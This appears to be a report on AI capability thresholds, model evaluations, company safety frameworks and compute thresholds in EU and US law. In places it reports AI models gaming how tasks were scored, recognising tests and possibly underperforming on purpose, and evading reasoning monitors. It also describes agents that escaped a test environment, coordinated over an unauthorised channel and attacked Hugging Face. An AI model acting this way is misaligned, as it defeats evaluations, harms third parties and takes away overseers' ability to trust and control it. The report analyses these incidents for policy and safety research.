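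### The ceiling of METR's tasks

Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the tester knows only that its ability is above the top of the scale. METR ran into this problem with its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its test contained too few long tasks. A fitted curve still gives estimates above 16 hours, but they depend heavily on the results of a handful of tasks.

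The June estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. The model sometimes exploited a flaw in the way a task awarded marks instead of doing the work. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust. The higher figure is about 25 times the lower one, a gap that would represent a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

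Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with an ability it has not shown if it could not have completed the task honestly, while counting it as a failure may understate the ability of a model that cheated because cheating was quicker. Testers would have to close the loophole and run the task again to tell these cases apart.

METR has since added much longer tasks, but AISI's hacking tests have the same problem. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at Zero Energy, so that test couldn't show whether a better model was slightly or far more capable.

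### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse than it could. Like poor elicitation, sandbagging weakens the evidence from a failure but not from a success.

OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that GPT-6 Astra was often aware of tests without mentioning it. So even after testers discard the attempts in which a model writes that it suspects a test, they can't assume it was unaware in the rest.

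The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra were hard to interpret for this reason. On OpenAI's own tests, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the easier set and slightly better on the harder one. Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements. SecureBio found some scores higher and others lower, with no clear jump in ability. Two experts thought the model was weak at inventing threats.

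Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. Ordinary differences between the tests, the versions of the model and how each group used it could also explain the results. Training a copy of the model directly on similar tasks could help to investigate this. If its scores jumped after very little training, it probably had the ability already.

### Estimating uplift from cheaper scores

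An uplift study can take months, by which time the developer may have released another model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating uplift from benchmark scores, which are much cheaper to collect. Researchers would fit a formula of this kind to past studies:

estimated uplift = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + ...

Each β is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point change in the corresponding benchmark score. With these values, a developer could estimate the uplift of a slightly improved model from its scores alone. The developer would run new trials with people only as occasional checks, or when the estimate passed a limit set in advance.

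The formula needs reliable uplift results for many different models, and those results do not exist yet. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found too few participants, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. The biology trial can't supply these results either, because it covered only one generation of models and could not distinguish their uplift from zero.

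In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure that takes even fewer resources. Perplexity expresses a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, in a different form. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the loss, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code.

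| Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | "Transformative" abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Further abilities, which he expects but cannot name |

The proposal is interesting because developers can predict loss before training. If certain abilities always appeared at a certain loss, a company could forecast a dangerous model from its training plan, much as physicists calculate critical mass. But the table's link between loss and abilities was observed in only one company's models, after they were trained. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Pachocki does not know which abilities would come with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

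Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers train and test on different data, so their figures are not comparable, and longer reasoning can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. He therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. A regulator could use perplexity to notice that a model is unusually advanced, but would still need tests of hacking or biology skills to find out what the model can do.

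### What developers have declared, and when

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main levels for each kind of danger, High and Critical. The company must not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. For a model that reaches Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

OpenAI first relied on its inability to rule out danger in July 2025, when its *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs, as High in biology and chemistry. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The biology trial, which used models from the same period, later found no clear benefit to novices. The precaution may therefore have come early, but the trial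 was too small to show that it was unnecessary.

In February 2026 OpenAI took the same approach to hacking and treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High at its release. Later that year it treated GPT-5.6 as High but judged that the model had not reached Critical, because in its tests the model could find weaknesses and parts of an attack but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. AISI's later tests support this decision, since GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy.

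On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical cyber threshold. That month it also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models and used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes one of the later tests, in which Astra found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user account complete control of the system. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached Critical and began releasing it two days later.

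Since October, OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, as Critical and limited it to selected security teams, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, rating both Critical in hacking and High in biology and chemistry. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating in AI self-improvement, while Sol fell below that level. Mowshowitz points out that the two models scored almost the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, although some other tests showed large differences.

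Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with new and potentially far more destructive ones. The company found that its models had reached CB-1. In June 2026 it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. It also found no sustained twofold speed-up in its research. METR's estimate of that speed-up is too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above or below that limit.

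| Date | System | Finding | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | At release |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in hacking, as a precaution | At release |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached | After training, in the system card |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 | High in hacking, but not Critical | Before release |
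| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in hacking not ruled out | During development |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in hacking | Two days before release |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in hacking | Before wider access |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI self-improvement | At release, after use inside the company |

None of these findings came before training. The August warning was the earliest relative to release, but it still concerned an existing model that OpenAI could test. A finding about a twofold research speed-up has to come even later, because a company must observe several months of progress before it can say the speed-up has lasted.

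The sequence also shows that a company may have little time between levels. OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking on 5 February 2026 and confirmed the first Critical one on 1 September, less than seven months later. Its framework calls for the Critical safeguards to protect a model during development, so a company that waits for proof that a model has reached that level will have them ready too late. By acting in August, when it could not yet rule Critical in or out, OpenAI gained more than three weeks compared with waiting for confirmation.

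### How precisely the thresholds are written

A test can settle whether a model has crossed a threshold only if the threshold is clear. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The definition includes no number for "many" and no standard of defence for "hardened". Zero Energy comes close to testing the second alternative, but OpenAI had to decide three months before AISI published the result.

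Anterola and colleagues compared this wording with that of other companies. OpenAI's High level for hacking and Google DeepMind's single threshold describe roughly the same danger, but OpenAI's refers to ability and Google DeepMind's to harm, so a model could cross the first without crossing the second. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described dangerous hacking abilities but left the exact threshold for later, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Companies also often use private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

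The most detailed independent review found similar problems across the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

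All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which left them free to decide later, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Some measured their risk against that of competitors, which could let the whole industry relax its standards together. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not already listed.

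The reviewers scored written commitments, so a company may act more carefully than its vague policy suggests, or ignore a precise one. Companies have since revised their policies, and Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear reason. An outsider would have trouble telling whether a company had raised a limit because it had better evidence or because its next model was about to cross it.

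Vague wording has some advantages when the science is this uncertain. A company that had written an exact benchmark score into its policy in 2024 might now have a threshold that every model passes. Precise thresholds would have to change often, and outsiders could judge those changes only if companies published their reasons.

### Danger before release

Most of these policies apply their strictest check just before release, because they assume a model does little harm while only its developer can use it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Exame, METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. A check at release would have come too late to prevent the attack, which happened during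 testing.

Good elicitation makes such accidents more likely. To find out the most a model can do, testers switch off its safeguards, give it powerful tools and let it work for hours without supervision. If the barrier around the test has a flaw, the model is in its most dangerous form. A model's use inside the company poses a similar problem for AI self-improvement, because the model could begin to speed up or sabotage research there. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

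OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. The company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it did worse than its predecessor on safety tests. That decision kept the model away from customers but could not have stopped it from escaping during training or testing.

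## Compute thresholds in law

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws for the most advanced AI models. These laws use training compute to pick out the models that need more scrutiny, and they leave it mostly to the developer to find out whether its model is dangerous. None of them bans training or releasing a model above a certain level of ability.

### Why legislators chose compute

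A company can forecast a model's compute before training begins, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) treats such early knowledge as an advantage. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, a state department must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of the models and companies covered. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will apply to them, how complicated this is to work out, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

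The European Commission gave similar reasons for a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which it uses to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission rejects a list of required abilities as unworkable because these models can do so many things. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, and may switch to another measure later.

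Compute thresholds also exempt small developers from the strictest rules. The European Commission estimates that training a model with 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions, and only a handful of companies make such models. A university group or a small start-up can therefore tell without testing its model that it is exempt.

### How to estimate the compute of a training run

Developers can estimate training compute from the model's design. For the usual kind of language model, the formula is

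C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only the ones in use.

A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text has a training compute of 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than three times the European threshold of 10^25, but about a third of the 10^26 that the American states use.

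The other method multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. If 20,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and reach 40% of that, they do 8 × 10^18 operations a second. They would finish the example run in about 52 days and pass 10^26 operations in about 145 days. If they reached only 30%, the total after 52 days would be 2.7 × 10^25 operations, so an error of this size would rarely change which rules apply.

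Journalists sometimes confuse this total with a computer's speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, for example, describes the American threshold as 10^26 operations per second.

### The European Union's presumption

A general-purpose model belongs to the AI Act's "systemic risk" class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Using more than 10^25 FLOP in training only creates a presumption that a model meets this criterion. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still has the original figure. The Commission must change the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms have improved.

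The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will pass it. With the notification, the company can dispute the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The company has to prove this, and if its evidence is too weak, the model stays in the class.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in the law's Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, benchmark results, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months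 and with new reasons.

Companies with a model in this class must evaluate it, including by attacking it themselves to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

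The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a significant impact on the EU market, which can come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money.

### The American thresholds

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states have since adopted the 10^26 threshold.

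SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts such a training run. If it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

Under California's SB 53, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new frontier model when it releases it, and must report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law therefore uses a compute threshold to determine which companies must set capability thresholds, but lets each company choose its own. The state can fine a company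 up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but can't fine it under SB 53 for setting the thresholds too high.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute and revenue figures. It shortens the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours and bars large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. Illinois adopted the same figures in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first of these laws to require independent audits. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a pre-signing version of the text, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, a narrower question than whether its model is safe.

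| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Report training and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
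| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement | From January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | 10^26 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | From January 2027 |

In the three states, the duties to publish a framework and risk summaries, file a disclosure statement and hire an auditor apply only to companies above the revenue figure.

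### What counts as a catastrophic risk

All three states define a catastrophic risk in almost the same words. It is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

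- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

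This is half of a risk threshold, because it specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. One company could estimate the yearly chance of such an incident at one in a hundred and another at one in a million, and both could argue about whether their risk was "material". The wording on cyberattacks is also narrow. If criminals closely directed a model through each stage of an attack that caused $2 billion of damage, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, because humans had overseen it.

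Neither 10^25 nor 10^26 comes from a calculation of when such harm becomes likely. The European figure is meant to capture the most advanced current models. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. It conceded that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this might require another law.

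### How fast the thresholds lose their meaning

If better software cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, the time until a tenth of it is enough is

t = ln(10) / ln(g)

If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold per year, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP will take less than 10^25 after about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold per year, this takes about 1.3 years. The table also includes the lowest and highest estimates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

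| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a tenth is enough | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 10^24 |

Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is the first that can break into a well-defended network by itself. At the threefold rate, another company could reach the same ability with less than 10^26 FLOP about eight months later, and no American state's law would cover its model. After about 2.7 years, a model with this ability could also be trained with less compute than the European threshold.

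To keep covering that ability, legislators would have to cut the threshold to a third every year. After four years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have fallen to about 1.2 × 10^24, and the rules would reach many of the small developers that legislators wanted to spare. But if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as companies spend more on training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and these can't all have been among the most advanced.

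The reviews that the AI Act and SB 53 require are meant to keep up with the frontier, so they are more likely to raise the thresholds than to lower them. Raising them makes sense if the greatest danger comes from new abilities that society has had no time to prepare for. It makes less sense for biological weapons, because a model that was dangerous in 2026 could still be dangerous in 2030, when dozens of companies can make one like it.

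### Abilities that training compute does not capture

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable, because OpenAI put more effort into reinforcement learning and other post-training on a smaller base model. If GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 FLOP and GPT-5 took less, the American thresholds would cover only the weaker model. OpenAI has not published either figure, so outsiders cannot check this.

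Compute for reinforcement learning counts towards the legal totals, but a given amount of it can add much more ability than the same amount of pretraining compute, at least in programming and mathematics. It is also harder to estimate, because the model generates many attempts at each task and the developer may discard most of them, so the formula 6 × N × D no longer applies.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model through post-training takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A company could use far less compute to train the model to hack or to stop refusing dangerous requests.

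None of the laws count the compute a model uses after training. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, so 100 million tokens take about 2 × 10^19 operations, or two millionths of the European threshold. Models got much further in AISI's simulated attack with a budget of that size, but their training compute, and therefore their legal status, stayed the same.

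In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, called the teacher. Training a new model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below every threshold for advanced models, even if training the teacher took a hundred times as much. The AI Act includes the compute used to generate artificial training data, but that is usually far less than the compute used to train the teacher. New York's legislature explicitly covered distilled models in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025. The final law counts only the original training run and later modifications, so a company could argue that a distilled model is a new one and that the teacher's compute doesn't count.

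Specialised models can also fall outside the three states' laws, which cover only models with broad training data and general abilities. A program that designs proteins would not be covered, however much compute its training took. No state has copied the separate biological threshold from the 2023 order.

### The dispute over the numbers

Under present laws, a company can train a model with 10^26 FLOP and release it, provided it tests the model or publishes its safety plans. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz argued in 2024 that governments were limiting how much mathematics people may do, and asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model trained with that much compute. This would be a serious objection if the laws banned such models.

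Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, made the more damaging criticism that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk, and that the thresholds would probably fail to reduce it. The evidence since then largely supports her. No one has derived a threshold from an estimate of harm, and GPT-5 shows that a model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more.

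Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored California's earlier bill, SB 1047, defended 10^26 as a way to leave out models already known to be safe enough. The models released by 2024 had all used less compute than that, and tests had not found them able to cause critical harm. The argument was reasonable at the time, but it would not stay valid as training became more efficient. At the threefold rate, a model trained two years later with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, would match one that needed 4.5 × 10^26 in 2024, far more than any of the tested models had used.

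The better defence of compute thresholds is that a first filter doesn't have to be accurate. Koessler and her co-authors recommend compute for that role partly for this reason. If the filter catches a harmless model, the company spends some time and money on tests and paperwork. Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, accepted that the thresholds don't capture exactly what regulators want, but thought this was a poor reason to do nothing.

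A filter works best when someone can correct its mistakes. The EU allows corrections in both directions: a company can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The three states allow neither, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under their laws, even if a test shows that it can help terrorists build a weapon.

### Spending, revenue and capability

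SB 1047 would have covered only models that also cost at least $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. The first version of New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's definition instead.

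Spending is a good measure of whether a company can afford to comply. As a measure of what an AI system can do, it becomes outdated even faster than compute, because chips also get cheaper. If the price of an operation halves every two years and software becomes three times as efficient each year, the cost of a given ability falls about 4.2-fold a year. An ability that cost $100 million would cost $10 million after about 1.6 years.

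The three states' revenue test is easy to check and protects start-ups. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell would be exempt from the main duties, whatever its model could do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still listed which companies to cover as an open design question in November 2026.

A capability threshold would relate more directly to danger, and the AI Act allows the Commission to classify models by benchmark results. But a company can't know before training whether its model will cross such a threshold, and testers would still need a way to choose which of the many models to test thoroughly. Regulators could use compute for that first selection and test results to decide what happens next. Yacine Jernite, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, wanted higher standards for models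 with a large impact on society, which may be small models that many people use and that a compute threshold could miss. The EU's criteria partly address this because they include user numbers.

### Models that never leave the company

The AI Act regulates models that companies place on the European market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the law excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The competition lawyer Huijts therefore argued in September 2026 that the law does little about dangers that arise during development, and that incidents in a closed test environment may fall outside it.

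The exclusion is limited, because the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company that runs its customer service on an unreleased model might therefore have to comply. A company that uses the model only for AI research probably would not, although Yudkowsky and Soares expect the greatest danger to come from that use.

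The American state laws cover internal use more explicitly. In California, a large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments, normally every three months.

California's SB 53 might not require a developer to report an incident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or an injury, and a third requires harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The fourth, the only one that might apply, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether its agents' conduct met that description, because it would have to file the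 report.

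## Ways to regulate when the threshold is unknown

Nobody currently knows how capable an AI system has to be before it could cause a catastrophe. Some people conclude that governments should stop development well short of any level that might be dangerous. Others think governments shouldn't restrict a technology until someone shows it is dangerous.

### Acting without a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against restrictions in 2024 in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*. They argued that a state should not limit its citizens' freedom because of disputed beliefs that a reasonable person could reject. They included estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI among these beliefs, because there are no similar past events on which to base a number.

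The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied that this principle would invalidate much existing law. Governments already act on pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without exact probabilities, although he accepts that AI is more uncertain. He also thinks history is some help if forecasters estimate separately how likely people are to build a superhuman AI, how likely its goals are to conflict with ours, and how likely it would then be to wipe us out. For the last estimate, they can look at the species that humans and invasive animals have driven to extinction. These precedents are loose, but Tokson's main argument doesn't need an accurate estimate.

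Since the 1920s, economists have distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they do not. For catastrophes whose probability is unknown, Tokson recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If unrestricted AI could kill everyone, and the worst a safety law could do is slow economic growth, the law is the better choice under maximin.

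Without some limit, this rule would forbid any technology that could conceivably lead to disaster. Tokson therefore reserves it for catastrophes with more than a trivial chance of happening, but that still requires a rough probability. He relies on a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or an equivalent catastrophe at 10% or more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which a lower share, 38%, put the chance that high. Either share makes the risk hard to dismiss as trivial.

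Maximin also gives no clear answer when both policies could end in catastrophe. A worldwide ban might cause a war over a secret data centre, or leave governments with surveillance powers that they never give up. Tokson himself accepts that policymakers could reasonably oppose a rule if they judged that AI's uncertain benefits outweighed its uncertain harms.

### The cost of error in each direction

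If governments set a limit too low, people lose the medicines, scientific discoveries and cheaper services that better AI would have brought. Some of this loss is permanent, because a patient may die before a delayed drug arrives. If governments set the limit too high, a dangerous AI system could permanently harm everyone.

In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal for a person to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. They think a low limit is an easy choice when the threshold is unknown. Nine of these chips would cost at least $270,000, so a limit that was too low would hold back only a few people's projects, while they argue that one that was too high would kill everyone. This is persuasive about hobbyists, but the chip limit is only one part of their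 plan. They also want to ban AI research, which would harm everyone who might have benefited from it.

Whether a restriction is worth its cost depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. If a restriction costs society one hundredth as much as the catastrophe would, it is worth having when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who puts that chance at 10% will think many restrictions could do this, but someone who puts it at one in 10,000 will reject any restriction that costs this much, because even a perfect one could lower the chance by only 0.01 percentage points.

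Either error could also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers. They reply that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with few checks on them.

### A ceiling far below any plausible threshold

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, published a draft treaty in a November 2025 report. It would ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. People could keep using existing models but could not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.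 The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP without calculating where danger begins. They would prefer to limit capability itself, but say that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They chose 10^24 because it is slightly below the compute used for models such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24), and they do not expect models trained below it with current methods to be dangerous.

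To enforce the ceiling, governments would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so a small unmonitored owner could hardly break the ban. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any data centre with at least 10,000 H100s or the equivalent. Police and inspectors would use sales records, interviews and whistleblowers to find smaller ones.

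New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes one of the key machines needed to produce them. That machine weighs 200 tons. Another country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce the supply chain.

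Like the compute thresholds in existing laws, a fixed ceiling becomes less strict as methods improve. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They point out that one idea can bring as much progress as years of ordinary work. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest adjusting the ceiling instead. An expert panel would lower it whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. They also want a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

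A ceiling is difficult mainly because it has to work everywhere, possibly for decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their own standard a treaty with that record would fail. AI also has far more commercial value than nuclear weapons, which gives more people a reason to cheat.

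Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty might fail and that governments do not yet want it, but they argue that waiting would make the treaty harder to enforce. As chips spread, inspectors have more places to search. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to check what people run on their chips as well as what they train, which is more intrusive.

### Capability triggers and the size of the margin

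A less drastic approach lets development continue until a system reaches a capability threshold that triggers action. In 2023, METR introduced the idea of company policies built on such thresholds, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory US national rules of this kind in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

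The trigger has to be below the danger threshold, because a company needs time to notice that a model has reached it and time to respond. Suppose capability doubles every four months, the company tests its models every three months, and new safeguards take six months to build. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger the day after a test. The company finds out three months later and finishes the safeguards six months after that. Capability has then grown for nine months, or 2.25 doublings. In general,

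safety margin = 2^((time between tests + time to build safeguards) / doubling time)

Here the margin is 2^2.25, or about 4.8. If models became dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, the trigger would have to be at about 8.4 hours. The table shows how the margin changes when only one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Required margin |
|---|---|
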